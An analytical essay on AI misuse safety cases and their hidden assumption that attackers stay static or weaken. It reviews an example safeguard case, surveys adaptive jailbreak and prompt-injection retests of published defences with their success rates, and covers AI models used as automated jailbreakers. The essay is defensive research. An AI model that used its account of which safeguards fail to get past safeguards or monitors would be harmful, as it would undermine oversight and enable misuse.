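# The hidden assumption in AI safety cases that attackers will not get stronger

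## What a safety case claims about attackers

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and aircraft have written them for decades, and the companies that build the most capable AI models began adopting them in about 2024. For an AI model, much of the argument concerns misuse by people who want its help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The developer tries to show that these people will fail, or that the model will add little to what they could do without it.

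The evidence in a safety case comes mostly from tests before release, but new attackers keep appearing afterwards. To apply the test results to those later attackers, a developer needs a premise about how attackers change over time. Often the premise, called the weakening-adversary assumption, is that attackers don't change, or that they become less of a threat as the developer fixes the weaknesses that are found. Developers seldom write this assumption down.

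### The parts of a safety case and where they come from

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough". In the paper's example, a risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people is at least one in ten million per year. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. The evidence, such as test results or expert judgement, supports the smallest claims. The scope lists the conditions under which the argument is valid, including who can use the model, how long the case holds and what the developer assumes.

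Buhl and colleagues list examples of what a developer might assume in a safety case, including that a safeguard resists jailbreaking. A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from helping with harm, and a jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. A very large claim about attackers can therefore enter a safety case as one line of its scope. Reviewers should ask whether that line is reasonable, but the developer has to provide less proof for it because it is an assumption.

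Safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Nuclear licence holders there must still produce an adequate safety case and review it periodically, under conditions set by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Other industries adopted safety cases after disasters. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) traces this history from the 1974 explosion at a plant in Flixborough, which killed 28 people, through the 1976 Seveso disaster in Italy and British regulations of 1984, to the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, which killed 167 men. In the resulting system, the operator writes the case because it knows the installation best, and an independent regulator challenges the case and can stop the work.

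A safety case can also do harm. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case, finished about a year earlier, had concluded that it was safe. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, later listed a dozen common faults of military safety cases in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). Two are relevant to attackers: safety cases described old aircraft as they were designed, ignoring ageing, and were not updated as the hazards changed.

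AI developers adopted safety cases partly because nobody yet knows which fixed rules would make an advanced model safe, and any rulebook would soon go out of date. With a safety case, the developer chooses the tests and safeguards and must then explain why they are sufficient. Leading developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK government's AI Security Institute set out a research agenda on them in 2024.

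Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases have lost part of the aerospace approach, in which an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions over its whole life. AI developers, by contrast, tend to call a model safe because they could not find problems with it at release. The team also notes that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate. That separation seems to me the most likely reason the assumption goes unnoticed, because safety cases traditionally deal with hazards like leaking fuel and worn metal, which can't study a safety case and adapt to it as attackers can.

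### Two arguments about misuse

Developers usually argue in one of two ways that people will not misuse a model. They may argue that the model cannot do the harm, whatever anyone asks of it (an inability argument), or that it could help but its safeguards stop people from getting that help (a safeguard argument). *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a diamond that may be safe from a robber because the robber is an infant or because the robber is in jail. The first reason is like an inability argument, and the second is closer to a safeguard argument.

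*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an inability argument for cyberattacks, which must hold with every safeguard switched off. The developer starts from the easiest harmful scenario, such as the model helping a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Testing this on real systems would be dangerous, so the developer substitutes practice exercises in which the solver must find a string of text hidden in a target system. If the model cannot raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the developer concludes that it cannot enable harder scenarios either.

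The argument that a model is incapable of causing serious harm is getting harder to make. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), AI models now surpass PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biochemical misuse. A high benchmark score doesn't mean that a model can produce a weapon, but a developer whose model scores this well can hardly claim it is incapable, so the safety case depends more on the safeguards.

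Developers protect against misuse with several layers of safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, ban the accounts of abusers, and add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and block the dangerous ones. To show that these safeguards work, developers use a red team, a group that attacks the system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. An example safety case on misuse, from the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit research group Redwood Research, relies on this kind of evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says developers have made progress on robustness, but finds that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

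A red team's failure to break in is reassuring only if real attackers are no better than the team. Clymer and colleagues therefore require the team to be "sufficiently competitive" with real attackers. A red team might meet this standard because it has private knowledge of the defences, can revise its attacks more easily than an outsider and can use AI to help. But Clymer and colleagues also warn that testers may spend less effort looking for jailbreaks than all users together spend after release.

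### Random failure and deliberate attack

An engineer who tests a bridge against wind does not change the wind. A developer who publishes a defence changes what attackers try.

Risk analysts often multiply three numbers: the probability of an attack, the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. Brown and Cox (2011) object in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that the first two depend on what the attacker knows, which the defender may not know. Suppose an attacker can carry out only one of two plans. Both sides believe that plan A would work with probability 0.3 and plan B with probability 0.6. A successful attack kills a million people if the target is unprotected. The defender can reduce that death toll to 100,000 for one of the plans, or to 200,000 for both.

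The conventional analysis predicts plan B and puts all the protection there. But let the attacker research plan B beforehand and learn for certain whether it will work. With probability 0.6 the news is good and the attacker goes ahead. With probability 0.4 it is bad, and the attacker falls back on plan A, which works three times in ten. The expected number of lives saved is then:

- protecting against B alone: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
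- protecting against both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The defence that the conventional analysis rejected is now the better one, though the targets and the budget have not changed. *Nature plays with dice* (2009) reaches a similar result in a different way. It finds that a defender does best to concentrate resources where they have most effect when the threat is chance, but to spread them to protect the most vulnerable sites when the threat is an adversary. Anyone with an account can research the safeguards on a public AI model, since each refusal or answer gives some information about them.

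### Attack pressure and successful attacks

Attack pressure is the number, skill, tools and persistence of the people trying to get past a system's safeguards. It differs from the number of successful attacks, which is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed. With 1,000 attempts a year and a success rate of 0.1%, one attack succeeds each year. If the attempts double and the success rate triples, six succeed, even if the safeguards are exactly the ones the red team tested.

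Inferring pressure from successes is harder. A fall in recorded successes may mean that attackers gave up, that they moved to another model or method (which criminologists call displacement), or that they succeeded and nobody noticed. A developer who detects only one of the six successes above will record the same total as in the year when there was only one and the developer caught it. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) makes the general point that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure.

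Counting attempts doesn't show whether attackers are getting stronger. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits until the chance of success passes some threshold. A more patient attacker makes fewer attempts, each more likely to succeed, so a quiet period may precede a worse one. A rise in incidents doesn't prove that attackers have improved either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports steep growth in AI misuse, particularly in cyberattacks and sexual abuse material, but more users, more models and better reporting could all contribute to that.

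### Three forms of the assumption

The simplest form of the assumption is that the list of attacks stays the same. A developer relies on it when using a static test, which replays known attacks, as evidence about the future. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), a paper on a classifier that the security company Sangfor keeps updating, criticises most classifiers for being trained on familiar harms and then frozen. Over two months, Sangfor's system added protection against 14 of 15 new threat scenarios, and the updated classifier outperformed frozen ones up to five times its size on six emerging threats. Sangfor was testing its own product, but the result is what one would expect if the list keeps growing. Attackers can also design an attack for a particular defence, which is called an adaptive attack. When researchers retested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, most of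 them failed.

A developer can drop that premise and still assume that the number and skill of attackers will stay the same. The red team may invent any number of new attacks, but the developer treats the team's success rate as the success rate of all future attackers. Clymer and colleagues call the gap between testing and use a distribution shift. One of their examples is a model that resists jailbreaking attempts when people devote few resources to them but fails when people devote many.

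The assumption's third form is that each patch removes a weakness and adds none. If so, a system must be safer after ten rounds of fixes than it was after nine. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this, since any update or retraining can alter a system's risks and invalidate earlier evidence. Patches are updates too, so a classifier retrained to catch one jailbreak may miss another that it used to catch.

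Inability arguments don't rely on safeguards, but stronger attackers can still undermine them, because what a model can do depends on what people connect to it. Attackers can add scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, and Clymer and colleagues note that advances in scaffolding have already raised models' abilities substantially. Goemans and colleagues add that a state may have private data on software flaws, which it could use to train a model better than the testers did. A developer who tests the model only with today's tools assumes that attackers' tools won't improve.

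Those tools are improving. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* estimates that models anyone can download are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. It's unclear whether this strengthens or weakens a safety case. An attacker can combine a free model with the one under test and get further than with either alone. But the better the free model is, the less the model under test adds, and a safety case is usually about uplift, the extra harm that becomes likely because attackers have this particular model.

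Writers on safety cases expect threats to change. Buhl and colleagues sketch an inability case with a buffer for one year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, and they suggest that a new jailbreak should trigger an update. Goemans and colleagues want developers to monitor the threat landscape and revise the case when it shifts. They warn that this could fail because harm may come faster than monitoring can catch it, and because developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model. The buffer can also be too small, since it is based on a forecast. An update comes after attackers have improved, so until it is made, the developer's risk estimate still assumes the earlier, weaker attackers.

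The assumption could still be true. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) models an attacker who weighs the expected damage from an attack against the effort it takes. When the defender invests more, the attacker may work harder to make up for the lower chance of success, or may cut back because attacking is no longer worth the effort. The paper offers the model for qualitative insight, since its quantities are hard to estimate in practice. We would have to look at the record of attacks to learn which response is more common against AI safeguards, and the answer may differ between attackers. A fraudster with a dozen other AI models to choose from will probably move on sooner than a group that needs one particular answer.

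## An example safety case for AI misuse and what it holds fixed

In May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Redwood Research, with collaborators at MIT and at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, published *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, a full safeguard argument for an imaginary developer. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces it as one possible way to get from test results to a decision about release. The paper lists its premises and puts most of them into formulas, so a reader can check which quantities can get worse after release.

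The hypothetical developer worries about novices who want help making a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. It has to show that its AI assistant adds less than a chosen amount of expected harm per year. To do so, it measures how long the safeguards delay a determined person, uses the delay to estimate harm, and commits to repeating the measurement for as long as the model is available. Writing up the argument is the last of five steps in AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which came out three months earlier. In the first step, developers state what their safeguards must achieve, and preferably which attackers they have in mind and what they assume.

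### How the developer measures delay

The developer gives a red team a set of requests representing what a novice would need to ask. Some real requests would be dangerous to show even to a red team, so the developer may substitute safer ones if it can show that its safeguards refuse them just as thoroughly. The staff who build the safeguards don't see the set.

Some of the red team are contractors with a record of breaking safeguards. They earn a wage and a bonus that grows with the risk they expose, and the developer drops those who fall far behind their colleagues. Members of the public can join through a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report weaknesses. They earn money only for requests they fulfil. Nobody on the team should own shares in the developer, since a shareholder might prefer not to find weaknesses.

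Red teamers may send the model any prompt. They submit the useful parts of its answers and get a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the unguarded model's help they have recovered. A high enough score counts as a fulfilled request. The developer plots the time spent against the number of requests fulfilled. If each request takes as long as the one before, the curve keeps climbing. If the curve climbs and then nearly flattens, the red teamer has found a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests in the domain.

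The test is in some ways easier than a real attack. Red teamers can take the easiest requests first, but a novice needs answers in the order the project requires them. Red teamers also learn at once whether an answer is right, while a novice who acts on a wrong one loses time. The test was designed this way so that any error in the curve would make the safeguards look worse than they are.

The main test leaves out account bans. A separate exercise measures how much time a determined user loses to bans, and experts then adjust the figure to account for illegal ways of evading a ban, which a hired team can't use.

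The test also adjusts the patching schedule. After release, the developer patches new weaknesses every 24 hours. On that schedule, a red teamer with a universal jailbreak could get answers to all the test requests before the next patch, though experts in the example judge that a novice has no use for more than three answers a day. In the test, the developer therefore patches after three fulfilled requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first. If the red team finds jailbreaks too rarely to show whether patching works, the developer can make several variants of each one and give them to different red teamers to see how far they get. This lets the developer observe how patches affect an attacker's progress instead of assuming that every patch helps.

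### From delay to expected harm

The paper's uplift model turns the curve into harm per year. Its main formula is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one, and t is the time a novice invests. The function f(t) describes how common attempts of each length are, and p(t) is the probability that an attempt of that length succeeds. The integral is therefore the average chance of success over short and long attempts. The developer computes the risk R twice, with the same a, D and f. R_none uses p_none, the chances of success if the assistant did not exist, and R_post uses p_post, the chances with the assistant and its safeguards in place. The uplift is the difference:

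U = R_post − R_none

(In the formula for R_none the paper prints p_pre, the chances with an unguarded assistant. This must be a slip, since it would make the uplift negative.)

Experts can estimate p_none from what they know of the threat, and p_pre with the help of tests of the model's dangerous capabilities. To get p_post, the developer stretches time:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The number of requests fulfilled is r, and Q is the number a novice makes per day without safeguards. E(r) is the total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests, and it comes from the red team. A novice needs r/Q days with an unguarded assistant and E(r) more days with a guarded one to reach the same chance of success.

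Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a novice makes three requests a day, and the red team spends 60 days on evasion to get 90 answers. Then 90 days with the guarded assistant are worth 30 days with an unguarded one. Suppose this threefold stretch holds throughout, each day with an unguarded assistant adds 0.03 percentage points to the chance of success, and each day without any assistant adds a ninth of that. If there are 20 attempts a year, half of them lasting 30 days and half 90, the expected successes per year are:

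- no assistant: 20 × 0.2% = 0.04
- unguarded assistant: 20 × 1.8% = 0.36
- guarded assistant: 20 × 0.6% = 0.12

The safeguards cut the uplift from 0.32 to 0.08 successes a year, or from about one every three years to about one every twelve.

### What the model holds constant

The paper lists six assumptions behind the uplift model. It says that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. The right-hand column below gives one way each could fail.

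| Assumption | How it could fail |
| --- | --- |
| Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt | Somebody finds a faster route |
| A fixed number of attempts occur each year, spread evenly | More people try, or many start at once |
| Attempts are independent | One group learns from another |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | The assistant attracts people who would not otherwise have tried |
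| Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unguarded assistant | Novices ask only for what gets through and find the rest elsewhere |
| Novices want a fixed number of answers per day and gain nothing from more | Novices automate part of the work and can use many more answers |

The number of attempts, a, is the most important fixed quantity for attack pressure because it multiplies everything else, so doubling the attempts doubles the risk. A developer who expects 20 attempts can enter 40 to allow for some growth. But the paper gives no method for choosing 40 over 25, and the result is conservative only while the true number stays below the one entered.

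The example safety case also holds persistence constant, though it doesn't list this assumption. It uses the same f(t) in R_none and R_post, so a novice who meets refusals for weeks is assumed to keep trying for as long as one who gets help at once. Real people might give up sooner, in which case the model overstates the risk. They might also keep going longer because each partial success makes the next answer seem within reach.

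The expected number of successes is the sum of the individual chances, even if the attempts are not independent and tend to succeed or fail together. The developer's sum is wrong only if one attempt changes the chances of another. For example, if a group reads about an earlier failure and avoids the same mistake, p rises over time and the sum is too low.

The assumption that the assistant affects risk only through time is harder to defend. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) treat the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes as separate quantities, and ask experts how AI would change both. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. In their models, AI generally increased the total number of attacks,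 most of all for phishing by amateurs and for data breaches. With the AI of the time, the estimated number of attacks fell for espionage by the most capable attackers, apparently because the estimators expected the tools to hinder them.

These numbers are weak evidence. Nine human experts worked on only one of the nine scenarios, language models simulating experts supplied the estimates for the others, and the team calls its results illustrative. Cybercrime also attracts many people who want money, and the few who might want to start a pandemic could respond quite differently. But the example safety case would miss any such effect, because it uses the same a with and without the assistant and so leaves any extra attempts the assistant inspires out of the uplift. In the invented example, counting ten extra attempts a year would raise the uplift from 0.08 to 0.14 successes, even though the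 safeguards are just as good.

Even the SaferAI method, which lets AI change the number of attackers, doesn't link that number to their chance of success. Murray and colleagues concede that one would expect more people to try when success is more likely, but they leave the link to future work.

The developer must also claim that its red teamers are more competent on average than individual novices, and have at least the same resources and information. This is easy to believe of novices working alone, but a novice could also copy a jailbreak published by someone far more skilled who has no interest in pathogens. The safety case covers this possibility in its plans for the period after release.

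### What the developer measures again after release

The developer follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, it keeps testing the safeguards for as long as the assistant is available, and it corrects a dangerous situation within one month. In these continuing tests, red teamers can spend months trying to get past the safeguards. They can search the internet for jailbreaks that others have shared and use a cash budget to buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a novice could.

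AISI expects new methods of evasion and more people trying them. This is compatible with the formula's fixed number of attempts, *a*, which counts only novices who set out to make a pathogen. The growing number of people attacking the safeguards also includes hobbyists and researchers who have other reasons, and anyone may use what they discover. Their work enters the formula through E(r), which falls when the red team finds or buys what they have made. The case therefore allows for more jailbreakers, but not for more would-be pathogen makers.

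It is uncertain whether E(r) is likely to fall. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites some evidence that getting past safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them. It also covers prompt injection attacks, which feed a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards. By developers' own figures, the success rate of these attacks has been falling slightly, but attackers who get ten tries still succeed about half the time. Because the evidence is mixed, a developer does better to keep measuring than to rely on a forecast. The authors similarly note that a developer that tests only at intervals has to guess how the curve moves between tests, which they consider hard to do well.

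However, a red team can't buy a jailbreak that nobody will sell. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that attackers may save a good jailbreak for a more capable model. In its toy model, the chance that an unused jailbreak still works halves every h months. The value of using it grows by one unit every τ months, the time in which models double in capability. The attacker's best delay is h/ln 2 − τ months, or zero if that is negative. With the post's value of 4.3 months for τ, an attacker whose jailbreak has a half-life of a year should wait about 13 months, and one whose jailbreak has a half-life of three months should use it almost at once.

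The post has no data on how many attackers reason like this. If some do, the red team's curve overstates the delay, and the developer may discover this only when a stronger model is available and a jailbreak can do more harm.

### The sudden universal jailbreak

The paper also simulates the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes every safeguard useless. Novices begin their attempts at random times, and until the jailbreak appears, their chances of success grow along p_post. The program then looks up how long a novice with an unguarded assistant would have taken to get equally far, and continues from that point along p_pre. In the invented example, a novice who is 60 days into an attempt when the jailbreak appears has got as far as a novice with an unguarded assistant would by day 20, and from then on progresses three times as fast.

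The risk rises gradually because an attempt counts as a success or failure only when the novice stops working on it. An attempt that ends the day after the jailbreak appears has had one day of easy help, while one that ends two months later may have had two months. Averaged over many runs with example parameters, risk crossed the threshold three months after the jailbreak appeared. The developer allows itself a grace period of one month to restore safety after a safeguard fails. The authors conclude that this is short enough, though they call the choice of one month arbitrary and say developers should rehearse their response before release.

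If no patch works, the developer can restrict access to the assistant. The argument therefore depends on the developer's willingness to restrict a product even when doing so loses customers, not on patches succeeding.

How much time the developer has depends heavily on how far below the threshold it started. In the invented example, the uplift climbs from 0.08 successes a year on the day of the jailbreak to 0.32 after 90 days. The risk crosses a threshold of 0.30 after 80 days, but with the same attackers and jailbreak, it crosses a threshold of 0.15 after about 18 days, well inside the grace period. A developer that operates close to its threshold therefore can't assume it has the paper's three months.

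The harm's slow pace matters just as much. The authors say that a month would be too long if a jailbroken assistant could help someone cause large-scale harm within a few days. They also assume that a novice's further progress depends only on the chance of success reached so far and the assistant available. This assumption leaves out a group that has prepared everything else and needs only one answer.

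The argument also assumes that the jailbreak changes neither the number nor the timing of attempts. This looks like the least plausible assumption in the paper, since news of a working jailbreak would encourage the people whom the difficulty had put off. But if the assumption is wrong, it matters less here than in the yearly estimate. In the invented example, newcomers who start on the day of the jailbreak need at least 30 days, so a developer that restores its safeguards within that time stops them before they finish. They keep the answers they already have, which at three a day could be 90 each. If the developer takes longer, the newcomers' attempts begin to count in full.

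The month also starts only when the developer identifies the problem, so if the threshold is three months away, the developer has about two months to notice the problem. Developers will probably hear of a public jailbreak quickly. A private one may escape notice for much longer, but it helps only the people who have it, whereas in the simulation everyone has it. The dangerous case is a jailbreak sold quietly to many buyers. The main protection against that is the red team's budget for black markets, which works only if the sellers deal with strangers.

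### Do the attackers in this case get weaker?

In the example case, no reduction in estimated risk comes from attackers losing skill or interest. Attackers may get better at bypassing the safeguards until the safeguards are worthless, and the developer has a way to detect this and a plan for it. The case therefore avoids the weakening-adversary assumption for attackers' skill and tools, but it makes the milder form of the assumption, that attack pressure stays level, for their numbers and persistence. The paper suggests in general terms that developers keep revisiting their assumptions and threat models, but it schedules new measurements only for the safeguards.

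They describe the uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and urge caution wherever a safety case is sensitive to its details. They leave harms that happen quickly as an open problem. They also doubt that the method suits harms that can come about in many different ways, since no set of requests could easily represent them all. For malware, they suggest that a developer might test a few particularly easy tasks instead. Making every estimate pessimistic is not a complete solution either, because a developer that keeps raising false alarms burdens itself unnecessarily.

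A developer could fix the premise about numbers by replacing the constant a with a forecast that grows, but would have little to base the forecast on. Murray and colleagues observe that the lack of biological attacks in recent years at least puts an upper bound on the risk. That bound comes mostly from years when novices had no capable AI assistant, so it is a poor guide to how many people will try now that one exists.

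## Twelve published defences tested again by attackers who adapt

The red teamers in the example safety case may try anything against its safeguards. Most published defences, however, have been tested only against a fixed list of known attacks. In October 2025 a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere retested twelve such defences with adaptive attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates above 90% against most of the twelve. Most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

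Two of the twelve defences protect against jailbreaks. The team tested the other ten against prompt injection, here meaning instructions hidden in an email, a web page or other material the model reads for its user. Misuse safety cases are mostly about jailbreaks, so much of this evidence is indirect. But both kinds of attack involve searching for text that makes a model do what its developer trained it not to do.

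### What the retest found

| Kind of defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; MetaSecAlign: 96%; StruQ: every case tested |
| A separate classifier that flags attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: 90% or more; PIGuard: 71% |
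| A hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | MELON: 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked; Data Sentinel: every case tested |

On the static test, attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, mainly because the underlying model was already trained to resist prompt injection. With no added defence, the static attack worked on that model only 5% of the time. Spotlighting lowered this to 1% and Prompt Sandwiching to 4%, but adaptive attacks then succeeded 99% of the time against both. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, 28% of the static attacks got past Spotlighting.

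The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so that test could not show whether either defence helped. Adaptive attacks succeeded 75% of the time with no defence, 69% with Prompt Sandwiching and 47% with Spotlighting.

PIGuard held up better than the other classifiers, but it cut the share of users' tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

The team left out defences that fix the model's plan before it reads any untrusted material, because the attacks would be bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Other defences that work outside the model have also done well. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested a set of fixed rules about which actions a model may take. The rules cut the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack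 succeeded against them only 2.6% of the time. But this was one handwritten attack on a small model, and the authors say that a stronger attack remains to be tried. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), only one of nine set-ups held. It used ordinary program code to check each answer before releasing it, and leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. This success probably won't carry over to misuse, because a program can look for a known password, but no fixed rule can pick out every answer that would help someone make a pathogen.

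### What the human contestants added

More than 500 people entered an online contest that covered five of the defences and ten models and offered $20,000 in prizes. Nobody told them that a defence might be present. At least one contestant beat every challenge.

Of the 29 scenarios that both the human contestants and the automated search attempted, the contestants together broke all 29 and the search broke 69%. Much of the human advantage came from having many contestants. Three of them tried all 29 scenarios. The best of the three broke 75%, and the other two broke fewer than the search did.

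Most individual submissions failed. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. At 0.4%, an attacker needs about 250 attempts on average for one success, which is a real obstacle for one person, but a crowd can easily make that many attempts. The individual rates are noisy, and attacks succeeded more often against some defences than against the undefended model, possibly because different people attempted different challenges.

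### Why a fixed list overstates robustness

The attacks in a fixed list are older than the defence, so the defence's developers can train on them or on similar ones. The companies that make the models have seen the list too. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence added to that model would have looked excellent.

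A static test also usually gives each attack one try. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, gave an attacking model ten tries at each of 300 harmful requests. The attack success rate rose by 8 to 40 percentage points, depending on the defence and the target. Against their strongest defence, it rose from 9.7% to 45.0% on one of the two small models they tested.

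They then hid the target's replies from the attacker on a sample of 100 requests. Against the strongest defence, the static attack had succeeded on 11 of these requests. The attacker succeeded on 41 without seeing the replies and on 48 when it could read them. Most of the gap on this model therefore came from persistence, and little came from learning about the defence. A safety case that assumes attackers will not become more persistent could be wrong even if they never become more skilful.

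Static tests can also lead a developer to choose the wrong defence. On the other model, two defences looked about equally good because attacks from the fixed list succeeded 7.0% of the time against the first and 8.0% against the second. Attackers given ten tries beat the first 31.3% of the time and the second 16.3%.

Researchers had learned much of this from image classifiers, which mislabel a picture if someone alters it in the right way. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini, who helped lead the retest, and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting such pictures. Other researchers kept breaking published defences with variants of simple, known attacks, and the field came to expect researchers to try hard to break their own defences.

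Nasr and colleagues explain why the habit of testing defences against attackers who adapt did not carry over from image models to language models. A program can find strong attacks on image models with little compute, and more reliably than any human can. Similar programs for text are slow, compute-heavy and unreliable, so a good test needs skilled people or a search that uses a lot of compute. Many authors reused old lists of attacks instead. They probably also had less incentive to test thoroughly, because breaking their own defence would leave them with less to publish.

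Some authors now limit their claims. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, claims robustness only to static attacks. It also reports an adaptive attack that made no progress in most set-ups, but declines to count this as evidence of robustness. That was the right decision, because an adaptive attack can fail because the attack itself is flawed.

### What hardening did for Gemini

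Google DeepMind ran both kinds of test on its own models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or a calendar entry. The attack succeeds if the model sends the attacker private information, such as a passport number, from an invented conversation. Against Gemini 2.0 with no defences, at least one of three automated attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time in every setting. A highly successful attack cost less than $10 to make.

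The company then trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of successful attacks paired with safe responses. Across 1,799 prompts, attacks made for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on the new one. Shi and colleagues say that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had stopped there.

Even when they let the attacks adapt to Gemini 2.5, the success rate fell by an average of 47 percentage points across the three attacks and two tasks. That is a real gain, but an attacker can choose the best attack. The best attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6% on the email task, but only from 100% to 94.6% on the calendar task. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so protection against the strongest attack carried over poorly to a tool the model had not been trained on.

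Adding a warning to the prompt not to reveal private information cut the attack success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had held the best attack on Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%, so here the warning did more than the training. But it would get in the way of a user who wants the model to share something private, and the authors suspect that it would work less well against more complex attacks.

### When the attacker is a better AI model

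The attackers in these tests were often AI models themselves, so researchers can measure what happens when the attacker improves and the target stays the same. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, set 22 open models, with their safety training removed, to jailbreak 29 targets. They tested more than 600 pairs on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two scores. The median curve is

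logit(s) = 1.73 × [logit(c_A) − logit(c_T)] − 0.79

where s is the share of requests on which the attacker succeeds, c_A and c_T are the attacker's and the target's scores, and logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)). Suppose a developer releases a model that scores 80%. The formula predicts these success rates:

- attacker scoring 60%: 8%
- attacker scoring 80%: 31%
- attacker scoring 90%: 65%

The safeguards are the same in all three cases. If a developer tested against the first attacker and assumed that later ones would be no better, they would eventually be wrong by a factor of eight.

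The formula is less reliable for targets than for attackers. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that in a large public contest, robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its general capability. Google DeepMind likewise saw Gemini become much more capable from early 2024 without a similar gain in robustness to prompt injection.

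An attacker's success also depends on more than general capability. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, had four reasoning models try to talk nine target models into answering 70 harmful requests. DeepSeek-R1 got a fully harmful answer from at least one target on 90% of the requests, but Qwen3 235B did so on only 13%, largely because it kept revealing its plans to the target. The paper's headline figure of 97% is the share of requests for which at least one attacker got such an answer from at least one target. Claude 4 Sonnet, one of the targets, gave fully harmful answers to only 3% of the requests.

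Newer models show the same pattern, though less smoothly. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had 16 copies of an attacking model work together on each of 100 scenarios, with a harmless action as the goal. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the copies succeeded within 150 attempts.

| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
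| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Average of all seven targets | 58% | 58% | 61% | 77% |

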